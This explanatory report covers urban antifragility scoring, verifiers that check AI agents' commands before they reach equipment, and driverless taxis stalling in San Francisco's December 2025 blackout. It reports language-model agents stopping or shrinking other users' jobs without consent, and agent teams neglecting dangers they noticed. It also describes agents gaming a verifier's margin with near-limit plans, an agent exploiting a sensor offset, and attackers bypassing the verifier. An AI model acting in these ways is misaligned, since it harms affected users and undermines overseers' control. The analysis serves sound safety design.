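### Scoring whole cities

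Some urban researchers use the word "antifragile" much more loosely. Uguet, Tollin and Morató (2025), in *Post-crisis Strategies*, drew fifteen principles of urban antifragility from earlier literature, including redundancy, diversity and public participation. *Transforming Crises into Opportunities* (Uguet, Tollin and Morató, 2026) then assessed 26 cities. It marked the ten highest-scoring cities on crisis response, adaptability, evolution and optimisation, and called a city antifragile if it passed 85% in every category. Singapore, Paris, Barcelona, Tokyo, Fukushima and New Orleans qualified.

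The labels depend on very small differences. Medellín had a higher overall score than New Orleans, 86.3 against 85.4, but was labelled only resilient. It scored 50 out of 60 for both adaptability and optimisation, while New Orleans scored 51, which is exactly 85%. Fukushima's crisis-response score was 84.6 before rounding.

More fundamentally, the method does not compare a city's performance under shocks of different sizes. It scores cities on innovation, learning and good management, which may well help them recover. But a rich city could score highly on all three and still have losses that grow faster than the shocks. The researchers also chose cities partly for how they had adapted after crises, so the sample is weak evidence of how often crises lead to improvement.

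### What AntifragiCity has measured

AntifragiCity is an EU-funded project that aims to help urban transport improve through disruption. Cardiff University leads the project, which has a budget of about €4 million. It began in May 2025 and, according to the Municipality of Larissa's *Horizon Europe* page, runs for 36 months. The pilot cities are Bratislava in Slovakia, Larissa and Thessaloniki in Greece, and Odesa in Ukraine. The project also helped fund the perimeter-control study. Ghoroghi is a member of the project, though he wrote his research agenda independently.

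In *AntifragiCity*, Rezgui, Ghoroghi and colleagues (2025) plan to control traffic with reinforcement learning that explores new actions more intensively after unusual disruptions. They describe all their results as projections based on preliminary simulations and theory.

A working draft, *Antifragile Urban Mobility System* (2025), explains how the project might measure success. It combines twelve indicators, such as the number of trips, spare routes, congestion and inequality, into a performance score. The Antifragility Factor is the average score in the second month after a disruption divided by the score before the disruption. A city that scored 0.60 before the disruption would need a factor of at least 1.08, or an average score of about 0.65 afterwards. The increase must also be too large to explain by normal variation.

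This factor measures improvement after a shock, so it is closer to extended resilience than to convexity. A city could pass because a new tram line happened to open in the second month. Like the +√s system, it could also improve after every disruption and still do better with steady disruptions than with varied ones. To test for convexity, the project would have to compare the factor across shocks of different sizes.

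The draft includes inequality but gives it very little weight. With the listed parameters, raising inequality from the bottom of its scale to the top would lower the target score by 0.03. An increase in trips of about 17% of the trip indicator's range would offset this. Under such a formula, a city could pass even as access to transport became much less equal, and a minimum standard would prevent that.

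The draft called for artificial data and standard test networks until the cities' data arrived, and it marked its sensitivity results as placeholders. Minutes from November record that the EU's project officer stressed the importance of gathering data from the pilot sites (AntifragiCity, 2025). By late February 2026, researchers were finishing their analysis of citizen forums in Larissa and preparing an EU-wide survey, according to later minutes (AntifragiCity, 2026). They were still arranging data agreements with the cities. Around then, Ghoroghi wrote to partners that validation and testing would start soon. The public results on CORDIS's *AntifragiCity* page include a map of urban disruptions and a communication plan.

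By early 2026, the project had collected views and catalogued events but had not begun to test whether any of the four cities gains from disruption. In December, Ghoroghi still listed how to estimate antifragility from pilot-city data as an open research question. Large shocks are rare, so it is hard to estimate the shape of a city's curve from a few ordinary years of data. Combining data from several cities would help, but only after adjusting for each city's capacity. Closing two lanes might barely affect Bratislava but paralyse Larissa, and without the adjustment that difference could be mistaken for a bend in the curve.

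Ghoroghi also suggests recording near misses, as aviation does, and running simulated stress tests based on real data. The most informative data tend to come from places in acute disruption, which may include Odesa, which Russia has attacked repeatedly since 2022. Ghoroghi wants stronger consent arrangements for such data and a review of whether anyone could use the data to cause harm.

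## An independent safety check between AI agents and equipment

Testing alone can't show that a learned agent is safe, so engineers can add a verifier, a separate component that checks each proposed action against limits before it reaches equipment.

The agent proposes a command, such as a new pump speed. The verifier predicts what the command would do to the plant, usually with a physical model, and compares the result with the limits. If the command is acceptable, it goes ahead. Otherwise the verifier either sends the nearest safe command or refuses, and a tested fallback keeps the plant running. The guard that stopped language models from overloading a simulated power network was one such verifier. Similar checks have run in real data centres and commercial buildings, but the most ambitious version, which would govern several competing agents in one building, is only a proposal.

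### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the basic idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture switches between a complex controller that performs well and a simple one that engineers can trust. Crenshaw (2008) explains that this combines the simple controller's safety with the complex one's features. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, shows a third part, the logic that checks for safety and switches to the simple controller.

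Sha illustrated this with a program that sorts a list. Quicksort is fast but fairly complicated, while bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The system runs quicksort first and checks that the output is in order with nothing missing. If the check fails or quicksort takes too long, the system runs bubble sort instead. The final list is correct whatever errors the quicksort code contains. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a cooling plan would overheat a building than to find the cheapest plan.

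Sha also used a simple model to show where a limited budget does the most good. He assumed that a program's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity C and falls in proportion to the effort E that goes into it. Leaving out a constant, the chance of running for time t without a failure is then

R(t) = e^(−Ct/E).

Suppose a controller has a complexity of 1 and the team has 10 units of effort. A single version has about a 90% chance of surviving one unit of time. If the team writes three independent versions and takes a majority vote, each version gets a third of the effort and has a 74% chance of surviving, and the vote is correct only 83% of the time. If the team instead puts a third of its effort into a fallback with a tenth of the complexity, the fallback has a 97% chance, and the rest can go into the complex controller.

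A plant can't return to an earlier state the way a sorting program can start again from the original list, so the system has to switch to the fallback while it can still prevent harm.

### Looking ahead before each command

Suppose a reservoir overflows at 5 metres and the water stands at 4.80 metres. Full pumping adds 10 centimetres in five minutes, and the inlet valve lets in another 15 centimetres while it closes. An agent proposes five more minutes of full pumping. A safety check based only on the next reading would allow this, because the level would reach only 4.90 metres. But an overflow would then be unavoidable, because the level would rise to 5.05 metres while the valve closed. If the valve starts to close now, the water will stop at 4.95 metres.

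A predictive safety filter is a verifier that looks for such traps. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, described one that works with any learning agent, and they published a revised version in 2021. At every step the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u_agent − u₀‖

subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), with all states x_i and commands u_i within their limits and x_N in S.

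Here u_agent is the agent's command, u₀ is the command the filter will send, and f is a model of the plant. S is a set of states from which a known, simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter must find an N-step plan that ends in S. If such a plan can begin with the agent's command, the filter sends that command unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the command as little as possible.

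Each successful search also provides a backup plan. When the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the previous one until the plant reaches S.

The real plant won't follow the model exactly, so the filter plans with limits that are stricter than the real ones, and increasingly strict for later steps. The tightening at step i is

ε_i = ε × (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)),

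where ε is the tightening after one step and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is smaller for a plant that feedback control can correct quickly. With the values that Wabersich and Zeilinger used in their experiment, the limits were 2% tighter one step ahead and about 38% tighter twenty steps ahead. Looking further ahead therefore costs room to operate.

In a simulation, a learning program had to swing a pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. With the filter, the program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, and never crossed the limit. It did cross the limit when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as its model improved.

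The safety filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep the plant within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, but only if the model's error stays within a stated bound and a safe plan exists at the start. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a recovery procedure that always has a solution because it allows some violation of the limits while steering the plant back to a state where a safe plan exists.

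### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

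Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. It then sent the best action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against separate limits.

This local check was the independent part of the design. It ran in separate software near the equipment and could reject a command even if the cloud software was badly wrong. The remaining safeguards resembled Simplex. The system monitored itself for violations and moved to a neutral state if it found one, and conventional rules could take over. Transfers were gradual because an abrupt change of controller can itself disturb a plant. Operators could switch out of AI control at any time.

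Gamble and Gao reported that cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level when the software launched and about 30% better nine months later. They had confined the software to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The figures come from a company blog post and compare different periods, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction from the advisory system drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

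Google's system also may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. The follow-up trials in commercial buildings provide some evidence that it was, because their developers describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

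### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes those trials, which Google and DeepMind ran with the building-controls company Trane. One agent controlled cooling for part of a university campus, and another for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the agent and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at the university and 13% less at the complex.

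This is better evidence than a comparison with past years. The savings may understate the benefit for an ordinary building, because the team had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand. The agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near capacity and the agent had few choices.

Every five minutes the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each, and the agent discarded a combination unless

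μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction for a quantity such as water temperature, σ is the spread of the ten predictions, u is the limit and α, here 1, sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 7.2°C, an average prediction of 7.0°C passes if the spread is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.3.

This test was part of the agent, which used the same networks to predict a command's energy use and its safety. An agent that searches 100,000 options for the lowest predicted energy use will tend to find those where its predictions are too optimistic. The building's own management system therefore mattered more as a safeguard. It ran separate safety checks and returned control to the conventional rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. A person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume.

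Writing down the limits was unexpectedly hard. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on their results. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, so the conventional controller took over. In other cases the limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues had to revise the list with Trane's engineers.

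The neural networks trained on old data also learned to predict energy use without taking the agent's actions into account. The conventional controller had hardly varied many of its settings, so the weather and the load were enough to predict energy use quite well. An ordinary accuracy score didn't reveal this problem. The team tested the networks on known relationships, such as the extra power that a second chiller uses when the load is low. Eventually, the team trained them only on data from the agent's own control, although it had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

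In one case, faulty sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which produced exactly 45°F in the pipe and saved energy while respecting the limit. But if the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm while every check showed it as safe.

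### Comparable systems today

More recent systems vary widely in how much authority they have. In October 2026 the AI company Phaidra announced that its Prism software would work across Aligned's data centres. Prism only reads data, looks for early signs of trouble and advises staff, according to Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*. NTT Data and Daikin planned a trial, starting in July, of software that adjusts cooling itself, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

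*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre in 2025. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that published evidence of deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. The survey also describes a study that supports the case for a separate check. In that study, copying an existing controller and then correcting unsafe actions before they took effect prevented far more overheating than penalising the agent for overheating during training.

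*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing such agents in stages. After simulations and tests with real hardware, an agent would run in "shadow mode", where it reads live data and computes commands, which the software records but doesn't carry out. Operators can compare these commands with what the existing controller did. The agent would then control a less important part of the data centre under supervision. Shadow mode is safe, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the agent's commands.

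### One afternoon in an office building

Google's and Trane's checks each protected a plant that had a single AI agent. Ghoroghi proposes a verifier for buildings in which several agents act for people with conflicting interests. His example is an imaginary office building on a summer afternoon, with illustrative numbers.

At 13:20:00 an agent for the power grid asks the building to use 120 kW less between 14:00 and 16:00, because the local power line is near its peak. The building has 60 seconds to commit. Fifteen seconds after the request, the building operator's agent proposes to let the chilled water run three degrees warmer, which would cut demand by 150 kW. It proposes a larger cut than requested because the payment rises with the reduction.

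The rooms should normally stay between 21°C and 26°C. The tenants' agent is allowed to raise the upper limit to 27°C in return for compensation, and it agrees to. A separate ceiling of 28°C protects everyone in the building, and nobody in the negotiation can raise it.

The verifier uses a simplified thermal model because a full one would be too slow. In the example, the model predicts room temperature over four hours to within 1.2°C, with 95% confidence. The verifier adds this margin to the central prediction when checking it against the 28°C ceiling, so the central prediction may not exceed 28 − 1.2 = 26.8°C. It checks the central prediction against the comfort range without the margin.

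| | First plan | Revised plan | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW | 120 kW requested |
| Highest central prediction | 27.5°C | 26.7°C | 27.0°C |
| The same with the error margin | 28.7°C | 27.9°C | 28.0°C |
| Verifier's decision | Refuse | Accept | |

The refusal arrives at 13:20:19 and lists both violations. The operator's agent replies at 13:20:42 with a plan that cools the building from 13:30, lets the water run only two degrees warmer and gradually restores normal cooling by 18:00. The verifier checks this whole period, including whether the early cooling would make the rooms too cold or overload the building's connection. It accepts the plan at 13:20:47, 13 seconds before the deadline. The payment depends on a baseline fixed at the time of the request, so the operator can't earn more by using extra power beforehand.

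The grid receives the full amount requested, and the operator loses only the payment for the additional 30 kW. A person could hardly have approved each step within a minute. People make their decisions beforehand, when they write the rules, and afterward, when they hear appeals.

The first plan fails both tests, so the error margin alone never changes the outcome in this example. It would do so only for central predictions between 26.8°C and 27.0°C. The result also depends heavily on the size of the margin. Ghoroghi says that real models of this kind commonly have larger margins, and any margin above 1.3°C would have blocked the revised plan too. With a margin of 2°C, the central prediction could not exceed 26°C, so the tenants' permission to go up to 27°C would have no effect.

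### Two tiers of rules

Parties can change an ordinary rule, such as the comfort range or a tariff, by recording the consent of those it binds. Changing an entrenched rule, such as the 28°C ceiling, requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's signature. Other entrenched rules include the chillers' safe operating limits, the maximum power the building may draw and a carbon allowance.

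Under Ghoroghi's test, a rule should be entrenched if the worst harm the present parties could do by changing it exceeds the worst consequence of making it hard to change. That harm typically falls on people who are absent from the negotiation. The same reasoning explains why errors are treated differently. Tenants and operators can put a price on the risk that rooms will be slightly too warm, but an elderly visitor has not agreed to any risk.

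The verifier doesn't need to check every rule in advance. For example, it doesn't block a plan over carbon emissions, because the amount from one afternoon is small and hard to forecast. Afterwards, the parties use meter readings to compare emissions with the agent's allowance, and an agent that persistently exceeds its allowance can lose access to the building.

An operator who believes a refusal was wrong can appeal to an independent body of human reviewers. The reviewers can rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model, using the actual weather and occupancy. They can also check how accurate the verifier was for similar plans it accepted, and when the sensors were last calibrated. If the verifier was at fault, the operator receives compensation. It is not settled who would pay, but Ghoroghi suggests the owner, the company that maintains the model, the agents' vendors or a shared fund.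 The verifier's status under European AI law is also uncertain.

### How the check can fail

A verifier replaces the question of whether the agent is safe with the question of whether the model is accurate, which is usually easier to answer. But the model tends to be least accurate in the situations that matter most. In the imaginary building, the error margin is re-estimated every week from past predictions. Nearly all of those predictions come from ordinary days, so they provide little evidence of how the building behaves at 28°C. A wider margin for conditions with few data would help, but it would also cause more refusals during heatwaves, when the grid most needs the flexibility.

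False sensor data can mislead both the agent and the verifier. If both read the same thermometer and it shows 24°C in a room at 27°C, the agent will propose too little cooling and the verifier will approve it. Separate software doesn't prevent this kind of common-mode failure. An attacker could also bypass the verifier by sending commands straight to the equipment, since many building networks barely check who is sending a message. Ghoroghi calls for authenticated sensors, automatic searches for implausible readings and a gateway that accepts commands only from the verifier. A few sensors used only by the verifier would also help.

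Agents can also learn to exploit the margin. An operator who earns more for each kilowatt has a reason to submit plans that only just pass and to look for conditions in which the model underestimates the temperature. If errors are symmetrical, a plan at the limit has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the ceiling. One such plan may be acceptable, but an agent that submits 40 in a summer should expect about one breach. Ghoroghi's remedies are to cap resubmissions, which makes the boundary harder to map, and to penalize agents whose results are repeatedly near the top of the error range. The penalties seem more important, because an agent that works in the building every day can map the boundary slowly without exceeding any cap.

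Mistaken refusals are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. A thermometer records the error if the verifier accepts a plan and the room reaches 29°C, but nobody can measure the temperature under a refused plan that would have peaked at 27°C. The company that maintains the verifier will hear about breaches but rarely about unnecessary refusals, so it has a reason to keep widening the safety margin. Rerunning a refused plan on a better model gives only another prediction. A partial solution would be to carry out some refused plans at weekends, when rooms are empty and the 28°C ceiling does not apply. The results would still have to be adjusted for the missing heat from people and computers.

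Sometimes no command is safe. A heatwave, a limit on the local power line and a broken chiller could together leave a building unable to satisfy all its entrenched rules, even on its normal schedule. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, handing control back to the conventional controller worked because the constraints were the problem and that controller could still cool the building. When the problem is in the physical system, a fallback may be no better than the agent. In April 2025, for example, Spain's automatic defences tended to make the high voltage worse.

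Someone has to decide in advance which limit can be broken first. An office might send people home, but a hospital can't, so it might exceed its power limit and have the network operator cut supply elsewhere. Ghoroghi treats the order of priority as an open research question and asks that people be able to see and contest it. The recovery procedure in *Predictive control barrier functions* can steer a plant back towards safety, but it doesn't determine whose safety should come first.

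### Safe agents that fail together

Verifiers that check each building separately can still allow a failure in the network the buildings share. Suppose ten offices accept a request like the one in Ghoroghi's example, and each adds 80 kW of early cooling at 13:30. Each office stays below its own power limit, so its verifier correctly approves the cooling. But together the offices add 800 kW to a local line with only 500 kW to spare, overloading it half an hour before the peak that the early cooling was meant to reduce.

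A single verifier for the line would catch this. It could approve six offices and refuse the rest, but the outcome would depend on who asked first, and a hospital that asked seventh would be refused. Each agent would also have a reason to ask early and to reserve more than it needs. Ghoroghi concludes that a verifier needs a rule for sharing spare capacity, but he doesn't offer one.

Experiments with language models show how badly agents can share without such a rule. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users a common resource that could not satisfy everyone. In some runs, one coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The tasks were simulated office work and involved no physical equipment.

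The table gives results for two Anthropic models. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
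| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Without messages, the separate agents reached only 7% and 2% on the computing budget. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other.

The reasons differed by task. In the computing budget task, many agents in larger groups never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients who were not booked by their deadline.

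Paliskara and colleagues found that agents arranging group meals and trips often acted before reading their messages. In at least 94% of completed runs, one user's special request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. The researchers then added a check that blocked an order until the agent had read everything. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them with the check and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the final order made almost no difference. A verifier can therefore enforce good procedure as well as physical limits, for example by refusing a command from an agent that has not read the latest grid warning.

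The agents in that study served different users, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar problem among agents with a common goal. They asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a balance. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs from a team of nine agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for programs from a single agent with the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1.

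Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams worked on their own parts, tested the complete program less often and fixed fewer of the dangers they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models instead of the largest, so a good result on one task is little help in predicting the result on another. All five models came from Anthropic.

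Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the responsibility and authority to fix any part of it. For the ten offices, this suggests that someone has to be responsible for the power line, because ten careful building operators may each assume that someone else is.

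Agents can also fail together simply because they make similar choices. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared warning led language models to avoid a road that had room to spare. In one mixed group, the humans averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Avoiding the road might be sensible for any one traveller, but it causes delays when everyone does it. Many buildings running the same model could similarly congest a power line by responding to a price signal in the same way.

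Deliberate variety can reduce this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25 in one model, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Another model made the same choice in every condition, so the method isn't dependable. A verifier could instead assign each building a different time to start cooling. This would work even if all the agents made identical plans, but a fault in the verifier would affect every building at once, so each building would still need a fallback that works without it.

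## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can cross junctions with dark signals by themselves, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so vehicles waited in the road, and a few got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews.

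Waymo's driving software is an AI agent that usually acts without human approval, but it did not help run the power grid or the traffic lights. The blackout is therefore good evidence of how an AI service performs when the infrastructure it depends on fails, but only indirect evidence of how an AI agent running a grid would behave.

### The power cut and the stoppages

PG&E, the utility that owns the substation, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found a combination of causes rather than a single failure, according to KTVU's *PG&E*. SFist (2026) reported that damage and moisture from an incident the previous month probably contributed, as did the building's layout.

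Most times given below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency submitted on behalf of the emergency services. The rest come from PG&E, T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025), CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

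| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | A first power cut begins |
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 13:09 | The main power cut begins |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
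| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stopped vehicles |
| 23:00 | About 100,000 customers have power again |
| Sunday, 07:00 | About 21,000 customers are still without power |
| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. In its filing, the company doesn't explain why the requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. The sun had just set, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

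Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, about two per vehicle. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), confuse the number of stoppages with the number of vehicles and refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

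The figure also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary car. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority's summary of a March hearing (SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*).

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn. If the software is uncertain, it may ask a remote worker to confirm before the car crosses, though the worker doesn't steer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

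A simple example with invented figures shows why the same check can fail in a larger outage. A company has 1,500 vehicles and 10 remote staff, who each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On an ordinary day the vehicles send 300 requests an hour at unrelated moments. By the standard formula for random calls, only about 4% of those requests have to wait.

Then the lights go out, and the vehicles send 1,800 requests in an hour. The staff clear 600 and leave 1,200 waiting. If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog after t hours is roughly

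backlog = (λ − cμ) × t,

where λ is the number of requests per hour, c is the number of staff and μ is the number each can answer per hour. Here that is (1,800 − 10 × 60) × 1 = 1,200. The last vehicle in the queue waits two hours for an answer that takes one minute. Even if requests then fall straight back to 300 an hour, the staff need another four hours to clear the backlog.

Each vehicle's request rate rises only from one every five hours to one every 50 minutes, so a test of a single car, with someone ready to answer, would reveal no problem. This is a common-mode failure, which appears only when many cars send requests for the same reason. A waiting vehicle can't send another request, so the queue can't grow longer than the fleet, but it reaches that length only when every car has stopped.

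Hiring more people is an expensive solution. The invented company would need 30 staff to keep pace with the surge, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Cutting the requests by three-quarters, to 450 an hour, would let the original 10 staff handle them all.

The workload of Waymo's remote operators during the blackout is uncertain. KQED reported in March that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or about 43 vehicles each. If those 70 work in shifts, each person on duty covers more than that. SFCTA lists the ratio of remote operators to vehicles among the details that Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing.

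Staffing may not have been the only problem. Soon after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed confirmations, according to an article reposted by LightSource. Waymo's later explanation to the CPUC mentions only the volume of requests. Extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection, so the car needs a safe way to act on its own.

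### Safe crossings and blocked streets

Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, without incident according to the company. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The vehicles seem to have done well at avoiding collisions at junctions, the usual concern when signals fail.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six for the whole of the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved more than one vehicle. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. These figures are probably too low, because staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

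Fire department records describe three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews:

- At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car before more units could get in. This was at 14:20, within the period when Waymo reports no notable trouble with dark signals.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 17:14. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 17:28 and again at 17:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
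- A Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue while crews were responding to a building fire nearby. The first unit had arrived within four minutes, but the car held up another. Dispatchers had sent Waymo a message to avoid the area at 17:32, and at 17:53 one of them was still on hold.

Waymo's hotline had its own queue, which failed at the same time as the first. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. Meanwhile, 911 operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

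There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

It is hard to say how much of the disruption Waymo caused. Dark traffic lights would have jammed the streets anyway, and the large majority of the 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA concedes that its records can't cleanly separate Waymo's effect on traffic from that of the dark lights. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move its vehicles themselves, while the city documented at least four.

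### When stopping is not safe

Designers of driverless vehicles treat a controlled stop as the safe response when the software can't continue. Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the vehicle should reach. Stopping works well for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can go around it until help arrives. Each stopped car poses more risk as more cars stop, because they block the ways around it.

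Suppose an ambulance has to pass through ten junctions, and stopped cars block each one independently of the others. If 1% of junctions are blocked, the ambulance has a 90% chance of getting through all ten. If 25% are blocked, the chance is about 6%. These figures are also invented, and real blockages cluster, but the example shows why a fallback that is safe for one vehicle can endanger a city when many vehicles use it at once.

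The harm a stopped car does also depends on where it stops. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo vehicles halted in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. A car that pulls over before asking for help can wait an hour without doing much harm, if it can find a space.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He meant that the cars had stopped and asked for help as designed, but the company had not prepared for so many to do so at once. This is largely right, though software and management are hard to separate here because when a car asks for help and where it waits are both design choices. Waymo has since changed both its software and its operations.

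Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. The company directed them to park or return to its depots in waves, and some presumably drove through more dark junctions on the way, which may help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension. Deciding earlier would have helped more than deciding faster at 17:55, because the cars could have left before the queue formed.

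### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company described more training for hotline staff, a system for prioritising urgent problems and better staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

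Marking a region seems the most useful of these changes because it reduces the number of requests instead of trying to answer them all. However, staff then check fewer crossings. How much this reduces safety depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go. Marking a region also only helps with blackouts, and an earthquake that damages roads would raise different questions.

The emergency and fire departments also wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. The company's representative couldn't commit to this at the hearing.

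### What regulators asked for

The CPUC wanted to know how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why, and how they had affected emergency services. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed the stoppage figures were confidential, then published the totals three weeks later. It also argued that the event raised no safety issue for the CPUC's new rules to address.

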